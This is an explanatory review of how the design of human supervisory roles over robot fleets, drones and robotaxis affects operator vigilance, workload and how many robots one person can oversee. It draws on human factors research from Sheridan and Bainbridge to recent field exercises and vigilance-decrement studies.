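# How the design of supervisory roles over robot teams affects operator vigilance and intervention

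## What a supervisor of robots does

Delivery robots, robotaxis, drones and warehouse vehicles mostly move without anyone at the controls. People still oversee them, respond when they signal for help and take over when they fail. Here, a *supervisor* is a person who oversees one or more automated machines and can intervene. In *supervisory control*, a computer runs the machine from moment to moment while a person sets the goals, monitors and intervenes. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined supervisory control in spacecraft, aircraft, power stations and factories since the 1960s.

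Whether a supervisor catches a failing robot in time depends partly on skill and alertness. It also depends on *role design*, the decisions somebody else made before the shift began, such as how many robots to assign and what to show on the screen.

### Sheridan's definition and the five functions

The standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) describes a person who divides attention among several displays and intermittently sends new programs to a computer, which is "in continuous direct control of a physical process". Most of the difficulties of the job follow from this mismatch between intermittent supervision and continuous control.

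Supervisory control began as a way to cope with slow communications. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 experimenters had found that people struggle to steer a remote arm or vehicle when its signals arrive late. The delay matters much less if the person sends a goal and the machine works out the movements. This method helps even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object or an approaching obstacle faster than a distant human can. Sheridan compares the relationship to that of a human boss and a subordinate, and notes that one command station can serve many robots. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) depicts this as one computer that interacts with the person, connected by a slow or low-bandwidth link to many computers that handle the tasks.

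Take an invented example. One person at a desk is responsible for twelve delivery robots that carry groceries along the pavements of a town. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, list Sheridan's five functions in the order in which they normally occur. For the twelve robots they look like this:

1. Planning: before the robots leave, the supervisor decides which streets they may use and which to avoid when the schools let out.
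2. Instructing: she enters the routes, speed limits and closed streets into the system. (Sheridan often calls this teaching.)
3. Monitoring: she checks that the robots are doing what she intended.
4. Intervening: she stops robot 7, which is edging into a building site, and gives it another route.
5. Learning: she marks the site on the map so that tomorrow's plan avoids it.

Chen and colleagues point out that how much a supervisor needs to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. A supervisor who seems overwhelmed in the afternoon may be dealing with the effects of a poor route plan made that morning.

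In practice, supervisors move back and forth between these functions. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御における人の役割* ("The human role in supervisory control"), describes two such loops and the errors that can occur in each. In one, the supervisor sees something odd and keeps watching to find out what it is. She can overlook the sign or misread it. In the other, she has halted the automation and must work out what to tell it next, and she can get the diagnosis wrong. Sheridan sometimes counted a sixth function; in *Automation*, he puts "diagnosing" between monitoring and intervening. This distinction is useful because a supervisor can spot a stationary robot at once and still not know why it stopped.

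The scheme has outlasted the machines it described, but it has changed. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents and identified seven stages, including waiting and reviewing finished work. A developer can wait to review finished code, but the supervisor of a robot crossing a road can't wait until it reaches the other side, so monitoring during the task matters far more with physical robots.

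### Levels of automation

How much a supervisor has to do depends on how much the computer decides on its own. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale from Raja Parasuraman's research group. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It informs the person as necessary at level 7, only on request at level 8 and only if it "decides" to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

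Neighbouring levels of automation can seem similar but give the supervisor very different jobs. Suppose a rubbish skip blocks the pavement and robot 4 has computed a detour along the edge of the road. At level 5, the robot waits until the supervisor clicks "approve". At level 6, it sets off after, say, ten seconds unless she cancels. With twelve robots to supervise, she is usually looking at another one. If she doesn't notice the detour in time, the delivery is late at level 5, but at level 6 the robot enters traffic on a decision nobody checked.

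Chen and colleagues advise designers to pick a level of automation that keeps the supervisor busy but not overloaded, and informed enough to act. At level 10, they note, the supervisor can only watch, and people watch poorly under those conditions. Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO research group on uncrewed vehicles, add that when vehicles make decisions outside the original plan, the supervisor must quickly judge whether those decisions are appropriate, perhaps for several vehicles at once.

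The scale is better as a description than as a prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in real control rooms. If a fleet runs at level 7, you know who decides on a detour but not how well the supervisor will notice a bad one.

### Watching, answering and driving

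A company that reports "one person monitors twelve robots" could mean any of three jobs.

In *continuous watching*, the supervisor looks at the robots or their video throughout the shift and has to notice problems unaided. Her attention tends to decline as a quiet watch goes on (the *vigilance decrement*), so she may miss some. In *supervision by exception*, she acts only when a robot or a monitoring system raises an alert or a request, and may do other work in between. This requires less sustained attention but relies on the software to detect problems. For example, a robot that has mistaken a cycle lane for a pavement may not request help because it hasn't detected its mistake.

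In direct control, the operator moves the robot herself. Goodrich (2013) quotes Sheridan's definition of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control", whereas the role described above is intermittent. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places direct control and supervisory control at opposite ends of a spectrum. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, 2005) uses a scheme with two intermediate forms: shared control, in which person and machine both steer, and traded control, in which they take turns. For road vehicles, the distinction between supervisory and direct control separates *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, from *remote driving*, in which that person steers, brakes or accelerates.

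One supervisor may do all three jobs within five minutes. Switching to direct control disrupts her supervision most, because nobody is watching the other eleven robots while she steers robot 7 around the building site. An experiment by Chen and Joyner (2009), which Chen and colleagues review, gives this concern some support. Participants found and fired on targets in a simulation while also driving, monitoring or managing a ground robot and occasionally answering messages. Their performance fell when several complex tasks overloaded them. When the robot was semi-autonomous, they could concentrate on the harder work and step in only when necessary.

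### What the designer of the role decides

The number of robots is the design choice that attracts the most attention, and researchers use the term *fan-out* for an estimate of how many one person can supervise at once. Other choices matter too, including whether the supervisor also answers customers' calls, whether she sees live video or only dots on a map, and whether she may send a robot across a road without asking a manager. The design also covers whether she works alone or with colleagues, how long her shifts last, and who is held responsible if a robot hits a pedestrian.

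*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and academic papers into six categories. It separates information that keeps a person aware of the system's state, such as a battery reading, from information meant to shape a decision, such as an alert with a recommended action. This distinction is useful for designing a supervisor's screen, which can show plenty of the first kind and almost none of the second. The categories mostly cover what passes between person and machine, but role design also includes staffing and shift length, which the employer decides.

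### Judging whether the role works

Four outcomes matter: how many failures the supervisor detects, how often she intervenes unnecessarily, how quickly she responds, and whether her response is correct. Improving one can worsen another. For example, a supervisor who stops every robot as soon as she has any doubt will respond quickly but will stop many that were working properly.

The first two outcomes need to be read together, using terms from signal detection theory. A *hit* is an intervention when the robot was about to fail, a *miss* is a failure without an intervention, and a *false alarm* is an intervention when the robot would have succeeded on its own. Suppose the twelve robots make 1,000 road crossings in a week, and 40 of those crossings will go wrong unless someone intervenes. The invented counts below describe the same supervisor under two different instructions.

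| Instruction | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intervene only if you are sure" | 24 | 16 | 48 | 912 |
| "If in doubt, intervene" | 32 | 8 | 140 | 820 |

Under the second instruction she catches 80 per cent of failures, up from 60, which looks like better vigilance. But her false alarms have risen from 5 per cent of the safe crossings to nearly 15. The usual measure of how well a person can tell the two kinds of crossing apart is

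d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The first row gives 0.25 + 1.64 and the second 0.84 + 1.05, about 1.9 in both cases. She has become no better at seeing trouble; she simply acts on weaker evidence. Had a new display raised her hits to 32 while false alarms stayed at 48, d′ would have climbed to about 2.5, and that would be a real improvement in detection.

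Acting on weaker evidence may still be the right policy. Here it catches eight more failures but adds 92 needless interventions, or 11.5 for each extra catch. That ratio is low if a miss means an injured pedestrian, but high if it means a meal arrives cold. Readers can't judge this trade-off from a study that reports only the share of failures caught. The calculation also requires a count of the occasions on which the supervisor rightly did nothing, which is easy to get for road crossings but rather arbitrary for an hour of continuous video. And a failure logged as a miss may be one that the supervisor saw but expected the robot to resolve.

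Crandall and Cummings (2007) argue for using a set of measures, rather than a single number, to cover the person, the robots and the interaction between them. They tested their set by checking its predictions of team size and effectiveness against data from a user study.

### Situation awareness and workload

*Situation awareness* helps to explain why a supervisor did well or badly. The standard definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor may perceive that robot 3 has stopped, understand that it is waiting for a gap in a crowd leaving a stadium, and project that robots 5 and 8 will meet the same crowd in four minutes. She can reach the first level without the other two, so a test of what she saw won't show whether she understood it.

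*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. Researchers most often measure it by asking people to rate it. In the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the scales in 15 pairs to show which mattered more, and these comparisons determine the weights used to average the ratings. The ratings are easy to collect and capture strain that doesn't appear in system logs. But a single score for a whole hour can hide ninety seconds of very high workload. Supervisors who never noticed a failure also have no reason to report that it was demanding.

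*Utilisation* is the share of available time that the supervisor spends acting on tasks. If the robots raise 18 requests in an hour and each takes 100 seconds, utilisation is 50 per cent. Even at this level, if five of those requests arrive at once, the last robot waits 400 seconds before the supervisor starts on it. Utilisation also excludes time spent only watching, so a supervisor who closely watches twelve video feeds without acting has a utilisation of zero.

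Physiological estimates, from heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity, can be taken continuously without interrupting the work. But a bright screen also affects pupil size and coffee affects heart rate, and people differ enough that each needs an individual baseline. Even a clean reading shows effort or arousal, but not which robot the effort went to. The three kinds of measure often disagree, which can be informative. For example, high ratings with low utilisation suggest a supervisor who is working hard at watching.

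### Bainbridge's argument

The most influential criticism of the supervisor's job predates delivery robots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, leaving the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, in the cases the designers could not solve.

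Automation also removes the practice that would prepare a supervisor to take over. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Operators recall how the process behaves more easily the more often they use that knowledge, and they develop it only through use and feedback. They take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, an advantage their successors would not have.

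A supervisor may also have to intervene without knowing what has been happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once from an automatic system has no such time and acts on minimal information. The supervisor of twelve robots faces a smaller version of this problem when robot 11 sends a request, since she may not have looked at that robot's street all morning.

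Designers install a computer because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to monitor it. This supervisor cannot verify the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. After the computer has performed well for a long time, she will also check it less carefully, a tendency now known as *complacency*.

Bainbridge reasoned from process plants and flight decks, and her paper is an argument with supporting studies rather than a test. Some of it transfers imperfectly to robots. She allowed that a machine should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, which a delivery robot can often do on a wide pavement but can't do on a level crossing. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and automation that fails obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it is beyond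 control. She was less hopeful about written procedures, because they cannot cover every case and the operator must fill the gaps. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to identify where such ironies persist. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the human factors profession's own remedies, which treat human variability as a liability although few of them would work without it.

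Bainbridge also saw an exception where alarms are frequent, because the operator then gets plenty of practice in her normal work. Twelve robots that often need help may therefore keep their supervisor in practice. As the robots improve, she loses that practice unless her employer gives her more of them, and then she knows less about each one when it needs help. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training the operator.

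## How many robots one person can supervise

An employer who gives a supervisor more robots as the robots improve needs some idea of how many one person can supervise. Researchers usually start by measuring how long a person can leave a single robot alone and how much attention it needs the rest of the time.

### The fan-out formula

*Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person must attend to the robot to restore acceptable performance. Crandall and Cummings include the time the person needs to understand the robot's situation and decide what to tell it, as well as the time needed to enter the command.

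Suppose a delivery robot runs for 300 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. When the supervisor has finished with robot 1, she has 300 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough to help ten other robots for 30 seconds each. With robot 1, that makes eleven. The general form, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed, is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

One person can supervise eleven robots only under ideal conditions. The robots must be alike and work independently, and each must need help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. She must also switch between them instantly and always know which is next. Even then, spending 30 seconds on each robot fills the whole 330-second cycle, so her utilisation is 100 per cent and she has no time to rest or to check a robot that hasn't signalled for help.

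Cummings and Mitchell added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one. It may also wait because she has lost track of it and has to regain awareness of its situation. (They counted waits in the middle of an interaction too.) The formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each interaction brings 30 seconds of waiting, 300 / 60 + 1 gives 6 robots instead of 11.

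Waiting time is hard to put into the formula because it depends on the number of robots, which is what the formula is meant to calculate. If the averages stay the same but the individual intervals vary at random (exponentially, as queueing theorists usually assume), each request from a team of six robots waits about 19 seconds on average for the supervisor to become free. With eleven robots, the average wait is about 64 seconds, even though she is idle for roughly a sixth of the time. The formula gives a limit of seven robots for a 19-second wait and four for a 64-second wait.

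Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on team size, not a safe staffing level. In this example, if a team has more than eleven robots, some will have to wait however well the supervisor works. She may still fall behind with a smaller team, because the neglect time of 300 seconds is an average and a robot may need help after only 20. Fan-out also depends on the standard set for acceptable performance. An employer who tolerates slower deliveries lengthens the neglect time used in the calculation, which raises fan-out without any change to the robots. The formula also does not account for failures that the supervisor never notices.

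### Testing the predictions

Crandall and Cummings compared four ways of predicting fan-out with what people could manage. Twelve participants each guided teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through an unmapped maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image. The score was the number of objects brought out minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

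The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. If robots are cheap enough, the extra objects may justify losing a few more robots.

None of the four methods consistently predicted this range. The simple formula's predictions rose almost in step with the size of the team used to take the measurements. This was due to neglect time, since interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams. People with two robots had spare time and adjusted routes and goals, which shortened each period of neglect, while people with eight left the robots alone until they arrived. So neglect time partly measures how busy the supervisor is, even though it looks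 like a property of the robot. Adding waiting time made the predictions more stable but too low.

Crandall and Cummings' remedy was to measure three aspects of the team. *Interaction efficiency* is how well a robot does while the person attends to it, and *neglect efficiency* is how well it does while she ignores it. *Attention allocation efficiency*, which the simple formula leaves out, is how well she chooses which robot to attend to next. They estimated this third measure by simulating near-optimal choices and comparing them with participants' choices. As teams grew, participants picked the right robot less often.

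Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation from measurements of a robot's performance with and without attention, the person's habits in choosing robots, and the time she took to choose. Averaged over 10,000 runs, it predicted scores reasonably well for teams close in size to the one measured, though it slightly underestimated performance. Its predictions were less accurate for team sizes further from the one measured, particularly when the measurements came from two-robot sessions, so a pilot with two robots per supervisor may be a poor basis for planning for eight. The simulated robots also always had exact information about their location, which real robots don't. Crandall and Cummings say that the kinds of measurement they used carry over to real robots, but that their results don't.

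### Fifteen drones or three

How many robots one person can handle also depends on whether supervising includes controlling them. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Their main finding was that one person can supervise up to 15 drones but control no more than three.

The figure of 15 comes from five reserve soldiers who only monitored the drones' health, such as engine and communications status. The researchers added drones as they improved the display in stages.

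| Display | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper checklist, one drone on screen at a time | 5 | 5 minutes to check each drone; exhausting in under an hour |
| All drones on screen, each reading marked normal, warning or fault | 5, then 10 | 2 minutes to check each drone; most faults noticed in about 5 seconds |
| Readings grouped into four categories | 10, rising to 20 | High workload and a sense of losing control once the 17th arrived |
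| One icon per drone on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 10, rising to 20 | 15 to 17 drones supervised; route deviations noticed in 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes |
| Graphs showing the trend in each reading | 10, rising to 20 | Up to 10 drones supervised; source of a fault usually found in under 5 minutes instead of 13 |

In the last row, the graphs helped people find out what was wrong, so they spent longer doing it and had less time for other drones. Although the graphs were the better tool, they lowered the number of drones one person could supervise, and an employer who judged displays by fan-out alone would have rejected them. The same five people went through the stages in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

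In one test, ten operators each had to control three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended, and the other three had only some success. An earlier test with two drones, one of which positioned itself automatically relative to the other, had gone much better. Operators kept a moving target locked for 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent with a single drone. In a later study, single operators coped with three drones when they had extra software tools and all the cameras were on one building. With four drones, they felt lost, and some stopped looking at one or more of the video feeds.

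In a comparison using ground robots, three people each steered one slow robot along a border fence while watching its cameras, and missed 6 per cent of obstacles. When the same three people watched the cameras of five robots and steered none, they missed 4 per cent. Three people are too few to settle much, but steering seems to have impaired their detection of obstacles more than watching four extra robots did.

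Porat and colleagues also compare their limits with those from earlier experiments, where operators managed four or five vehicles when they had to approve the computer's suggestions and eight to twelve when they only had a chance to veto them. Approval and veto are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, so part of the extra capacity may come from decisions that nobody checked.

### One hundred robots and two commanders

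A much larger number comes from a field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) emphatically conclude that one person can.

The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the buildings for printed tags that represented intelligence, hostile fighters and explosives. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to go to a medic or fly home. On the main days, the team used between 81 and 93 real vehicles and added simulated ones. One person, the swarm commander, directed them all through a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the robots directly.

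The commander could supervise many robots by giving commands to groups. The commander could point at a building and order a search, and the software chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, which then planned their own routes. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, so that a single signal could launch a whole phase. The fan-out formula does not describe this kind of job because it assumes each robot needs its own interaction time, whereas here one interaction could set dozens of robots to work.

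Two commanders took turns, and the researchers estimated their workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. The researchers counted an estimate of 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent, though the paper reports 3.2) reached that level.

Overload came in bursts. The worst shift had 127 overload estimates, 70 of them in the first 35 minutes, while important visitors were watching. Vehicles were blocking one another above the launch area. Normally the commander would have let them sort themselves out, but with an audience he or she began issuing extra commands. The highest estimate of the whole exercise came during that shift, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been neutralised. A longer period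 of overload followed, lasting 3 minutes 35 seconds, as the commander tried to establish how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

The next day the mobile network kept failing. The longest overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came as the commander tried to issue commands through the malfunctioning system. Later in that shift, drones began falling in high wind while the display was receiving no position data.

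One commander later described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles. The software would assign both real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to select vehicles one by one. The commander also described "flying blind" on another occasion, when position data ran at least half a minute late.

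In each of these cases, the commander had gone back to dealing with individual robots instead of groups. The number of robots mattered less. This commander's highest rate of overload by far, 9.5 per cent of estimates, occurred in an hour with just 26 simulated vehicles, compared with 0.5 per cent in a three-and-a-half-hour shift with at least 80.

There are good reasons not to treat "one person, a hundred robots" as a staffing level. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. Their colleagues in the field changed batteries and watched for danger. Because of rain, four of the twelve recorded shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so instead of measuring visual workload, the researchers used an average from a model of a person supervising a single drone. The estimate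 of visual workload therefore could not rise when a commander looked at more robots, although this is the part of the workload one would most expect to rise.

More important, Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' strain but not how many failures they caught or missed. An operator who fails to notice a stranded robot may still have a calm heartbeat. Two commanders would also be too few to establish how often operators miss failures. Even if they had caught 20 failures out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Because both had built the system, their results would also be weak evidence of how well other employees would do.

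### When the number changes during a shift

Fan-out treats the number of robots as fixed, but robots break down or join the fleet, and an operator may take over a colleague's robots at the end of a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect the operator. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

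In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by two at most from one clip to the next. The direction of the change hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect reported workload. After a small reduction, people tended to rate a clip as at least as demanding as when the previous clip had shown the same number of drones, and some of the effort of watching the larger group seemed to linger. After a small increase, they rated it as equally or less demanding, as if the smaller group had eased them in.

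The second study had 18 people and changes of between 4 and 16 drones. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases, while the lingering workload disappeared. Workload moved closer to its usual level, although Hunt and colleagues had predicted that bigger jumps would push it further away. They interpret this as a mental "reset" brought on by the shock, but that is a guess. Each person saw each change only three times and the paper reports no significance tests, so the lingering effect may just have been too small to see.

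The practical suggestion for someone assigning robots is to add them a few at a time and remove them in larger batches. This is sensible to try, but seven seconds is very short, and nobody in these studies had to keep watching for an hour, send a command or decide whether an odd-looking robot needed help. According to the paper, software could often flag a vanished drone automatically.

Too few robots may also be a problem. In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to keep small robots inside an arena by pressing a button that made the robots turn. Between 1 and 15 robots moved at a time, for up to five minutes. People generally found larger numbers harder and more arousing, but with only one robot moving, time seemed to pass more slowly and they felt less absorbed. These ratings of how the task felt don't show whether people were more likely to let a single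 robot escape.

### Seventy agents and three thousand robotaxis

Robotaxi companies seem to have far exceeded all these limits. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated the same figures at the end of March.

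Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

Waymo says that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. They answer requests that the cars send, and the car can reject their advice. This is supervision by exception, in which the agents together serve whichever cars ask. By this account, an agent watches no vehicles between requests, even though the fleet has 43 cars per agent. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* says that 70 people "oversee" the fleet, a word that suggests each agent monitors a set of cars.

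Both numbers in the ratio are also imprecise. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including any that are parked, charging or under repair. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle, while other agents work from centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Only some of the 70 agents can therefore move a car after a collision.

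The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent doesn't show how often the cars need help or how long they wait for it. By the fan-out formula, an agent who spends 30 seconds on each request could handle 43 cars only if each car ran for 21 minutes between requests, before allowing for waiting time. If each request took two minutes, each car would have to run for 84 minutes.

Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the average human attention per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if every agent worked without a pause, the average ride could receive no more than about 106 seconds of attention, or 53 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation. Most rides may need none and a few may need ten minutes, and those few determine how many agents must be free at once.

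In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven operators of automated vehicles how often people intervene. According to Axios, Markey said that none of them disclosed it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that the frequency "varies". When asked for its policies on the ratio of staff to vehicles, it gave no ratio. May Mobility argued that such figures change quickly, are not comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by these figures, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a senator who wants to know whether there are enough staff.

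Aurora's reply contains a better argument for a high ratio. The company requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the motorway. If that works, a long queue causes only delay and inconvenience, and one supervisor can serve many more vehicles than the laboratory limits suggest. But this safeguard protects a truck only if its system detects the problem, and adding agents who wait for requests would not help anyone notice a truck with an undetected problem.

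## Staying attentive when little happens

Whoever is already watching a robot has to catch the problems its software misses, but people watch well only for a short time. Psychologists have known this since the Second World War and still disagree about the cause. The cause matters when designing a supervisor's shift because a tired supervisor needs rest, a bored one may need more to do, and one who has grown reluctant to raise an alarm may need different instructions.

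### Mackworth's clock test

On long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay, British radar observers were missing blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes Mackworth's test. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

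The National Academies chapter reports that detection fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Participants who took a break recovered completely.

Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces three curves from tests with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to just above 50, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other. Even before the decline, participants were missing roughly 15 to 30 per cent of signals.

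The size of the decline is less certain than its existence. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that detection of stationary signals, such as a spot of light, declined only slightly, with nearly all of the loss occurring within about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses for moving signals to tired eyes. He also complained that experimenters rarely measured how well people detected the signal when fresh, and that averaging over 10 to 30 minutes hid the period of fastest change. A supervisor watching robots on video mostly looks for moving signals, so the larger losses are probably the better guide.

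### Tired, bored or reluctant

One explanation is that watching wears people out. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* sets out this *overload* account, in which searching a sparse display for a hard-to-spot signal is stressful and drains mental resources that people cannot easily replenish. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews supported this account in 2008 when they found that watching is demanding even when it looks restful.

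The *underload* account starts from the opposite premise. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes it as the view that watching demands so little that people begin to respond automatically and their minds wander.

Boredom can't fully explain lapses in attention, because a busier display often makes them worse. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect signals less often and more slowly when there are more ordinary events around them, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A supervisor's ordinary events are the crossings that go well, so giving her more robots could make her detection decline faster. But the chapter also describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Neither account predicts both results.

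People may also see as well as before but become less willing to report what they see. False alarms help distinguish this from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the supervisor of the twelve robots catches 32 of 40 failures in 1,000 crossings when fresh, with 48 false alarms, but only 24 of 40 in the same number of crossings late in a watch. If her false alarms have also dropped, to 12, her sensitivity (d′) is still about 2.5 and she has only become more cautious about reporting. If they stay at 48, d′ falls to 1.9 and she has become worse at detecting failures.

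Klein and Feltmate trace sixty years of argument over whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals or only more cautious about reporting them. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found greater caution and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss. In 1979, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, across many kinds of task.

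Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. In most modern experiments people make almost no false alarms, so false alarms cannot fall much as people grow more cautious. The added caution then shows up only as missed signals, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity even if actual sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, Thomson's group asked people to report words for four-legged creatures. For some participants they mixed in lures, words for creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the growing caution remained. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored much of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with the critics and consider a wholesale rejection of sensitivity loss unwarranted.

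In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried another method, varying the strength of the signal and comparing responses early and late in the task. People who miss even an obvious signal have probably stopped paying attention, since neither caution nor poor eyesight explains the miss well. McCarley and Yamani found more of these lapses late in the task, along with greater caution and some loss of sensitivity. When another group applied the method to a large earlier dataset, lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

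*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that periodically telling people how they are doing reduces the decline in vigilance. The overload account has trouble explaining this, because feedback doesn't give people a rest. The account could still hold if feedback leads people to use more of a shrinking supply of effort. The paper suggests testing this by giving feedback on tasks of differing difficulty.

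Of the proposed causes, growing caution has the most consistent support, and lapses are the most likely additional cause. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) still treats the cause as an open question.

### Four hours with four vehicles

Supervisors usually have more freedom than a person who watches a clock hand and can only report when it skips. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute over whether this freedom protects supervisors from the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. Hancock blames the decrement on typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control in ways that real workplaces may not. Warm and his colleagues hold that automation makes a decrement more likely,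 however good the display, because it turns active controllers into monitors.

MIT News describes military drone operators who work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting while automated systems keep the aircraft running. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a milder version of this work, in which one person supervised a team of vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones, while software did most of the planning.

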